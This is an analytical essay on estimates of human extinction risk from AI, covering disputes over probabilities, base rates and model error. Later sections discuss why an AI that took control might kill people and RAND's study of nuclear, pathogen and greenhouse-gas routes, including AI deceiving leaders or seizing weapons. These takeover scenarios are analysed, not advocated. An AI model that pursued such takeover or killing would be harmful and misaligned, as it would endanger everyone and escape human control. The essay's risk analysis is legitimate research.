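Nearly all of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises, disempowerment and the difficulty of alignment. Replacing Thorstad's figures for these with Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise the result to 0.7%, about 30,000 times his own estimate. Both multiplied the same number of premises. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people could build such systems by 2070, so faster progress would hardly change his answer.

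Accepting Thorstad's figure for alignment requires being 99.9% sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. It is hard to be that sure of anything about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the incidents of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world where alignment is hard, they should raise the probability that it is hard from 0.1% to about 1%. His final estimate would then rise tenfold, but only to about one in 500,000.

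### Low forecasts that already count on precautions

Several of the tournament teams' low forecasts relied on new laws, safety research or limits on what AI may control. This supports readers of Hanania's article who objected that some optimistic forecasters must already expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. This matters because some people cite low forecasts as evidence that governments don't need to regulate AI. If a forecaster gives extinction a 0.4% chance because she expects precautions to prevent nine out of ten disasters, she would give it a 4% chance without them. Her 0.4% is therefore not a reason to drop those precautions, though it can help to answer whether the world needs more than she already expects.

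In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because it depends on people choosing to keep AI under control. Thorstad's estimate depends less on such choices. He might expect some help from governments, but he doubts that AI will seize power mainly because he sees no good argument that it would want to.

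## The view that no probability can be justified

Narayanan and Kapoor object to low estimates as well as high ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. She can point to past cases, derive the number from a theory they both trust, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction by AI.

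Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and they call the frequency of an event within that set its base rate. A car insurer that picked a different set of drivers might get an accident rate 20% higher or lower, which is still accurate enough to run a business. Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction by AI has no reference class because nothing like it has ever happened.

A trusted theory can justify a probability without past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a burglar because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of AGI.

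The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI could cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They also doubt that a good record of forecasting elections or wars shows who is right about an unprecedented event.

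Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using estimates of extinction risk to restrict people's freedom, but not to academics or companies making such estimates. A democratic government, they argue, owes the people it restricts a reason they could accept. They also doubt that officials read the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic. They accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. They would like more forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and military spending, where forecasters can build a track record.

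### Asteroids have both data and a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and scientists can extrapolate to larger ones from the way frequency falls with size. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis et al., 2024), a report for the US government, estimates that an asteroid about 30 metres across hits Earth every 100 years, one of 300 metres every 100,000 years, and one of 3,000 metres every 10 million years. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests everywhere.

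New evidence can change these figures. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite a rate of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least a kilometre across, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have since worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids above that size. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the resulting chance of an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, which is 24 times lower.

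However, the asteroid figure is the probability of an impact, and nobody has measured how often an impact kills everyone. Some scholars think people would survive an asteroid as large as the one that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. Estimating the probability of extinction by asteroid therefore still requires some judgement, though much less than for AI.

Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters predict losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. They give AI less than a 5% chance of causing the largest by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, is more doubtful about extrapolating from small AI disasters to large ones. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend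 would describe current technology. Large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones, but a superintelligence might do things that no weaker system would try.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The most ambitious attempt at a base rate for human extinction uses the whole history of the species. Suppose natural causes have the same chance, r, of wiping out humanity each year. The chance of surviving T years in a row is then

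(1 − r)^T

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so a high value of r would mean that our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky.

| Chance of extinction each year | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10⁸⁷ | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 1.6 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 0.01% |

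Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. Other species give similar results. Corrected for gaps in the fossil record, the typical lifespan of a human or near-human species was about 970,000 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

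These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that even an old danger such as a volcanic eruption could be worse now, because modern civilisation is fragile in ways that hunter-gatherers were not. The record for a new technology begins only when the technology does. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and they would have had a 10% chance of surviving that long even if the weapons had a 2.8% chance of causing extinction every year. Nobody has lived with superintelligence, so T is zero, and (1 − r)⁰ is 1 whatever the value of r. Our survival so far is therefore no evidence about whether a superintelligence would be perfectly safe or would kill everyone on its first day.

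Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made dangers are much greater than natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the risk from natural causes.

### How the answer depends on the start date

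The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which can give a probability for an event that has never happened. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

To apply the rule to extinction in the next 100 years, a forecaster has to decide when the record starts and how long a trial lasts. The table counts only completed trials.

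| Start of the record | Each trial is a year | Each trial is a century |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years ago | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| The first AI research conference, 1956 | 58% | 50% |
| The release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 96% | 50% |
| The first superintelligence, not yet built | 99% | 50% |

If each trial in the last row lasted a day, the answer would be 99.997%.

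Before the first trial, Laplace's rule assumes that the probability per trial is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so it gives the event an even chance of happening in that trial. This means an even chance of extinction this century if each trial is a century, but an even chance of extinction by tomorrow if each trial is a day. The starting assumption hardly affects the estimate when there is a record of thousands of centuries, but determines it entirely when there is no record.

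### Species, technologies and prophecies

A forecaster might instead look for cases that resemble the feared event, such as a species meeting a more capable one. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species are known to have disappeared since 1900, and bases its calculations on 29,400 evaluated species. That is a loss of about 1.8%, compared with a natural rate of 0.02% per century. But most vertebrates don't compete with people for control of anything. The other human species came closer to doing so, and all of them are extinct, some probably because of our ancestors. This method therefore gives a probability of about 2% or 100%, depending on which species count as similar.

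The record of dangerous technologies gives a lower figure, since none has wiped out humanity. How much lower depends on how many technologies are counted. By Laplace's rule, a list of only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons gives the next technology a 1 in 5 chance of causing extinction, while a list of 100 inventions that frightened people at the time gives about 1 in 100. People will use the longer list if they expect AI to resemble electricity, but not if they expect it to resemble a weapon or a rival species.

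Failed predictions of doom are another popular reference class. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. With a thousand failed predictions, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 0.1% chance of coming true. But most of those prophets had no evidence for a date or a cause, while today's warnings come partly from people who build the technology and can describe how it might go wrong. A list limited to scientists who warned about their own inventions would be much shorter and give a higher probability.

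The reference classes in this comparison range from 0.1% to 100%, and none is clearly right. Narayanan and Kapoor say the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition, which seems correct here. The classes can still help check overconfidence. Someone who says 0.001% should be able to explain why the fate of the Neanderthals is irrelevant. An estimate of 99% should come with an explanation of why all those earlier warnings were wrong.

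### Nobody records an extinction

A list of past technologies or prophecies is also flawed because only survivors can compile it. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to add it.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) illustrate the effect with a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening and that people would have a 10% chance of surviving. Of 100 planets facing these odds, 50 would on average have no eruption, and people would survive on five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 planets that still had people, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 9% as the true frequency would underestimate the probability of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive such an eruption, people would never find one in their planet's past, however common these eruptions were.

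Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it is not. *Against Anthropic Shadow* says the argument for the bias works only if very many planets have observers and we make one particular choice about which observers to count ourselves among.

Much of the disagreement is about whether your own existence counts as evidence. Suppose 100 planets face a danger that is equally likely to be harmless, in which case all of them survive, or deadly, in which case only one does. If you take your existence for granted, you would find that your planet had survived in either case, so the odds stay even. If you count your existence as evidence, the odds become 100 to 1 that the danger is harmless, because 100 times as many planets survive if it is. Common sense supports the second answer, since a man who survives a firing squad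 of fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the effect could invalidate their limits on the rate of natural extinction. In their simplest model, it loosened the strictest limit by only about 20%. If the annual risk were 1 in 1,000, most species that survived long enough to study their own past would have reached that point within about a thousand years, because the slower ones would have died out first. So a record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising. Their result fails only if a species needs an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to develop science. They find that implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

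Their defence depends on a long record, so it can't support the argument that AI must be safe because people have survived every invention of the past century.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Theories have their own problem with very small risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

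P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give a risk of one in a million. The reader's overall estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

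Serious flaws in risk calculations are common enough that the chance of an error can exceed the calculated risk. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Before a particle collider opened on Long Island, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the physicists' argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the safety argument ignored observer selection. The corrected figure was lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

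The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for an AI catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that he has overlooked something important, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if he has, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, or 500 times his figure. This reasoning also lowers estimates near 100%. Someone who gives extinction a 99% chance if her argument is sound, but allows a 10% chance that it isn't and a 20% chance of extinction in that case, should put the overall chance at about 91%.

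One objection is that such reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping the pencil and holding on to it are equally likely to end it, so the risks cancel out. They also show that independent arguments can reduce the doubt. Physicists gave three separate arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, so a flaw in one would not matter if another held. Likewise, a sceptic about AI risk who has several independent reasons for thinking AI safe can justify a lower probability of extinction than one who relies on a single reason.

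Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters must allow for errors in their models, but they draw a different lesson. No model can be used to calculate the chance that it is mistaken, or how high the risk would be if it were. Both 1% figures in the Thorstad example are guesses, and they determine the answer. Model error is therefore a strong reason to reject extremely small estimates, but it can't be used to work out better ones.

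### Acting without a number

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not they write it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and postponing the launch was an option. The paper argues that when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for Metaculus, likewise argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that such estimates can help policymakers.

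A decision can imply a probability. Suppose a regulation would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI. If a government values each of 8.2 billion lives at $1 million, the regulation is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about 0.006%. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the regulation is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it says that nobody can know the risk.

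But it may not accept those figures. If it doubts that the regulation would work, its refusal is weak evidence of how likely it thinks extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor even expect restrictions on AI development to make extinction more likely. They also reject this kind of cost-benefit calculation for extinction, because the stakes are so large that replacing one unsupported guess at the probability with another can justify almost any policy.

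A reader of their essay asked how they can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They argue that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That argument could justify rejecting a ban without a forecast, but it can't support a prediction about what the ban would do. They recommend policies that would work across a range of possible risks and still help if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. That seems a fair test, and a policy chosen mainly because it is cheap could fail it.

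Another option is to replace the single number with a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you can be sure of only one star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two reflects how much you don't know.

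Lohn shows that a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean two different things. She might have strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or she might have almost no evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. In his example of the second case, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who heard only "25%" couldn't tell which she meant.

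Ranges still depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide how strong the evidence is. They can also be too wide to guide policy. A government told that the probability is between 0.1% and 99.7% could cite the lower end to justify doing nothing, or the upper end to justify banning advanced AI. Willis and colleagues gave the US government no probability for an AI catastrophe, calling it "deeply uncertain", and recommended more research and plans that can change as evidence arrives. Officials who follow that advice still have to decide how much to spend on precautions in the meantime.

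## Whether an AI that took control would kill nearly everyone

Carlsmith calculates the probability that people lose power over their future, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. To estimate how likely the first outcome is to lead to the second, a forecaster has to judge what a misaligned AI would do with eight billion people who could no longer stop it. Soares and Yudkowsky have argued about this in writing with Paul Christiano and with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. All four think a takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about how many people would survive it.

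### Three reasons to kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI might kill people. Killing could help it win or keep control, its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable, or its goals could call for people's deaths.

Killing to win control makes most sense for an AI that is only slightly more powerful than humanity, because people could still launch missiles, sabotage its power supply or build a rival. These deaths would come during the takeover or soon afterwards, and Greenblatt thinks they could range from almost nobody to a majority of people. He points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Readers commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* replied that coup leaders want people to rule, or foreign buyers for the country's minerals, and that an AI would need neither. Greenblatt answered that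 an AI could also build up power slowly, in which case mass killing would provoke a strong response early on and be unnecessary by the end. But he accepts that the danger grows with the number of rogue AIs, because only one of them would need to see an advantage in starting a pandemic.

MIRI argues that an AI that had already taken control might still face a threat from a second superintelligence built by humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares adds that taking people apart for materials would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building one. AI risk researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that an advanced AI society would have the resources for several AI police officers per human.

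An AI's industry could kill people as a side effect, even if the AI had no hostility toward them. Soares describes a completely indifferent AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, and leaves the Earth to freeze. It would also burn the planet's plants and animals if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Christiano thinks climate damage from very rapid industrial growth is a more plausible cause of death than the Dyson sphere. In either case, people would die as industry expanded after the takeover, and nobody would survive unless the AI took specific steps to keep them alive.

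An AI might also care about people in a harmful way, because its training would have involved them so heavily. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brains so that they approve of it. Christiano suggests that it might want to use the Earth in particular as a giant data centre, or might not like humans very much. How many people died, and when, would depend on the AI's goal.

### What it would cost to spare people

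Greenblatt's case for survival starts with how little an AI would lose by keeping people alive. He expects that this would probably delay its industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that went on to settle other galaxies would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources through such a delay. Christiano guesses that the loss would be between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and he notes that people spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

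An AI that wanted to use even fewer resources on people could keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. It could also keep them only as uploads (computer simulations of their brains), using perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence wouldn't have a reason to spare Earth's sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which he could easily afford to give you but almost certainly won't.

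The hope that an AI would keep people alive to trade with them rests on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two invented countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours to supply itself with 30 of each | Hours worked with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

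With trade, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with the same food for less work, even though Freedonia is better at making everything. But this result depends on Sylvania keeping its land, and a superintelligence could probably get more from using the Earth's sunlight than from anything people could offer in return for it.

A commenter on the essay objected that an AI could lose more than it gained by killing people, just as the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but would be worse off for doing so. The AI would have to overcome some resistance, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology would need almost no resources to kill people, and that even a short delay would put some distant stars permanently out of reach as the universe expands. Both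 sides are comparing the tiny loss to the AI from killing people with the tiny loss from sparing them, and nobody can measure either.

The claim that an AI would lose little by sparing people also depends on the AI being patient and having no rivals. If several AIs were fighting, one that paused for a few days to protect people could lose a large share of the available resources to a faster competitor, even though the delay would take almost nothing from the AIs as a whole. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

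Yudkowsky says his essay refutes only the claim that people are safe because the Solar System is large. He agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily support them, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

Soares's essay is about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky made the same point on the podcast Bankless (*Transcript*), where he compared it to writing a system that is Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time. Somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11.

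Christiano thinks this argument assumes that developers would have to make an AI care about people on purpose. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. Humans give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, although no one designed them to be kind. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care slightly, but he thinks 10% is too low.

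A reader of the Redwood Research notes put it at 10–15% and attributed only about one percentage point of that to training, arguing that an AI trained to have real concern for people probably wouldn't have taken over. This objection is serious but not decisive. The average AI trained on human writing may well be kinder than one that has already betrayed its makers, but many human usurpers have cared about their subjects while caring more about power.

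Even if an AI cared slightly about people, whether it saved them would depend on how it made trade-offs. Suppose it could settle a billion galaxies, and saving the Earth meant giving up one of them. An AI that sets aside a billionth of its resources for people would save them. An AI that prefers the extra galaxy to the Earth would let people die, even if it would have saved them when it had nothing to give up. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the second AI to a shopper who likes apples but likes peaches a hundred times as much. Unless she wants variety, she buys only peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches.

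Greenblatt means the first sort of concern. He thinks it is natural because humans often show it, and he doubts that many people would kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thinks this kind of concern is a poor fit for AI trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has observed an AI with real power making such a choice, so both views rest on intuitions about AIs that don't exist yet.

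An AI's slight concern could also take a form that doesn't help people, such as the paradise for nematode worms that Soares and Yudkowsky imagine. Soares also suggests that an AI trying to preserve humanity might replace it with a version the AI preferred, which he would count as killing everyone.

### Bargains and hidden observers

An AI might also spare people because it expected to benefit. During a takeover it might need human allies, who would be less willing to help if it were killing other people. Afterwards it might care about its reputation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that had killed its makers would look untrustworthy to any other AI it later met, including one built by aliens. Another commenter replied that a superintelligence would see humans as a type of rock, so destroying them wouldn't count as breaking a deal.

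Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to an alien civilisation that wanted to revive them. But he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone.

An AI that seemed to have taken control might also spare people because it couldn't be sure that its victory was real. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that behaved kindly. Even a small chance of a reward could be enough. If sparing people took a billionth of the AI's resources, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a reward equal to a thousandth of its resources would be worth ten times what it gave up.

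Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The usual reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish the same belief. Somebody observing the AI might likewise prefer brain scans to living people, or have no interest in humans at all. The argument also works only if the AI takes such possibilities seriously before it kills everyone.

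### Greenblatt's figures

Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that on average it would kill about half of the people alive. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs that no human group controls seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where the AIs gain that power by making deals with people and mostly honouring them.

He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. Death includes being changed, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. It doesn't include being uploaded if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

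These definitions don't quite match the threshold of 5,000 survivors. If an AI killed all but 1,000 people and kept those in a zoo, that would be an extinction-level event but not extinction in Greenblatt's sense. If everyone agreed to have their minds uploaded, there might be no biological humans left, though by his definition nobody would have died.

| Cause | When people die | Large share of people die | Extinction |
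|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | After the takeover | 25% | 15% |
| Winning or keeping control | During the takeover or soon after | No figure, but on average a quarter of people die | 5% |
| Goals that call for it | Depends on the goal | 8% | 4% |

The figures for winning or keeping control assume that industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction. If the three causes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 22%, close to his rounded 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the average share of people killed across all takeovers to about half.

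The figures for industrial growth depend mainly on whether the AI has some reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that it has at least a slight reason, from its own preferences or from trade, and initially a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough to save them. Together these give a 68% chance that people are spared. He then raises this figure a little because the AI might care a lot, or might not want rapid growth.

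Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, the top of the range given by the reader who doubted that an AI would care, makes the chance that industry kills a large share of people about 88%. If the same proportion of those cases end in extinction as in his estimate, the chance of extinction from industry alone is 53%.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and he has changed his estimates several times. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case, which implies a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later lowered the 50% to 20%.

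After publishing the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of people to 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. The 25% seems to refer to industrial growth alone. If so, adding the other two causes brings the total chance of an outcome like extinction to nearly a third.

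### From the chance of takeover to the chance of extinction

Suppose everyone in this exchange gave a takeover a 20% chance. Soares and Yudkowsky don't say in their essays how likely a takeover would be to cause extinction, so the table uses 90% for them.

| View | If a takeover happens | With a 20% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | 25% chance of extinction | 5% chance of extinction |
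| Greenblatt, first comment on Soares's essay | 33% chance of extinction | 6.7% chance of extinction |
| Christiano | 50% chance that billions die | 10% chance that billions die |
| Soares and Yudkowsky, illustrative | 90% chance of extinction | 18% chance of extinction |

Christiano's answer is for billions of deaths, so it is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction. The other results range from 5% to 18%, even though the example uses the same chance of takeover for everyone. That is a large gap for one step, but the disagreement about takeover itself is much larger. Carlsmith's estimate of disempowerment is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's estimate of catastrophe. Different views about what an AI would do after taking control can therefore explain a good part of the disagreement among people who are worried, but little of their disagreement with sceptics like Thorstad.

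Multiplying Carlsmith's 5.4% for disempowerment by Greenblatt's 25% gives a 1.4% chance of extinction. The true figure may be lower, because Carlsmith includes some scenarios in which AI gains power peacefully. Greenblatt leaves these out, and they would probably kill fewer people.

Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between a takeover killing 25% of people on average and one killing 90% should change anyone's actions much. By his figures, a 20% chance of takeover already means 820 million expected deaths. Shulman thinks the difference matters for honesty, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares cares mainly about the long-run future of the universe, and told Christiano he hadn't thought much about whether a few humans might survive.

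### People who want mass death

None of these figures covers the case in which a person orders an obedient AI to kill everyone. That would not require a misaligned AI, and any reasons the AI had for sparing people would not protect them if it followed the order.

The desire to kill nearly everyone is generally thought to be very rare. Most violent groups want land, power or revenge, and expect to survive to benefit from it. Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that wanted nearly everyone dead, partly because there are few others. Nobody has a reliable count, but even if only one person in 100 million wanted this, there would be 82 such people in the world. The danger depends less on their number than on whether any of them could get a powerful enough AI, and whether other people's AI could stop them.

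A ruler with no wish to kill everyone might still want far fewer subjects once robots did all the work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines such rulers aiming for a world population of perhaps 20,000. Reducing the population to that size would kill more than 99.999% of the people alive today, but the number of survivors would still be four times the threshold for an extinction-level event.

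## Whether a sudden catastrophe could leave only a few thousand people

A person or an AI that wanted nearly everyone dead would still need a way to kill them. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined three possible threats. They concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, but they couldn't rule it out, and they thought one of the threats posed a real danger of extinction.

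### How RAND tested the idea

Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer doubts that percentages for extinction by 2100 help policymakers, so the team looked for physical and practical limits.

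The researchers counted only the death of every human as extinction, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Showing that something couldn't kill everyone therefore doesn't quite rule out that it could push the population below 5,000.

The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easier to defend. A danger can be serious even if nobody can describe in advance exactly how it would kill the last person. But a single sound scenario would refute the hypothesis.

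### Bombs, germs and gases

The researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers thought AI couldn't cause a launch "at present" because of the safeguards in command systems. Governments could weaken those safeguards by involving AI in launch decisions.

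The team's other argument applies even if safeguards fail. Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and Vermeer expects that some people would survive if an AI launched them all. There are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Climate scientists disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, and another group's prediction of much less soot. Five billion deaths would still leave about three billion people alive, over 600,000 times the threshold.

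Pathogens worried the researchers more. They thought someone could probably design a combination that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard the news, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

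Specialists also disagree about the earlier steps. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggests in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much cleverer AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a project would more likely fail, because a mistake at any stage can ruin it. Published estimates also differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that two biosecurity researchers called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while Toby Ord put the risk at 1 in 30 over the next century. Ord's figure probably includes some futures with many survivors, since he was estimating existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

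Climate change produced the most alarming result. Vermeer doesn't think carbon dioxide could kill everyone, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, less of these gases by weight than the world's annual plastic production could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their own hypothesis.

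Living far from other people offers some protection from a bomb or a disease, but none from a change to the whole atmosphere. However, producing so much gas would be hard to hide, and the planet would take time to heat up, so people would have some chance to notice and respond. The team also found it unclear how AI would help cause such a disaster. Somebody might cause it without AI, which makes it weaker evidence about AI in particular.

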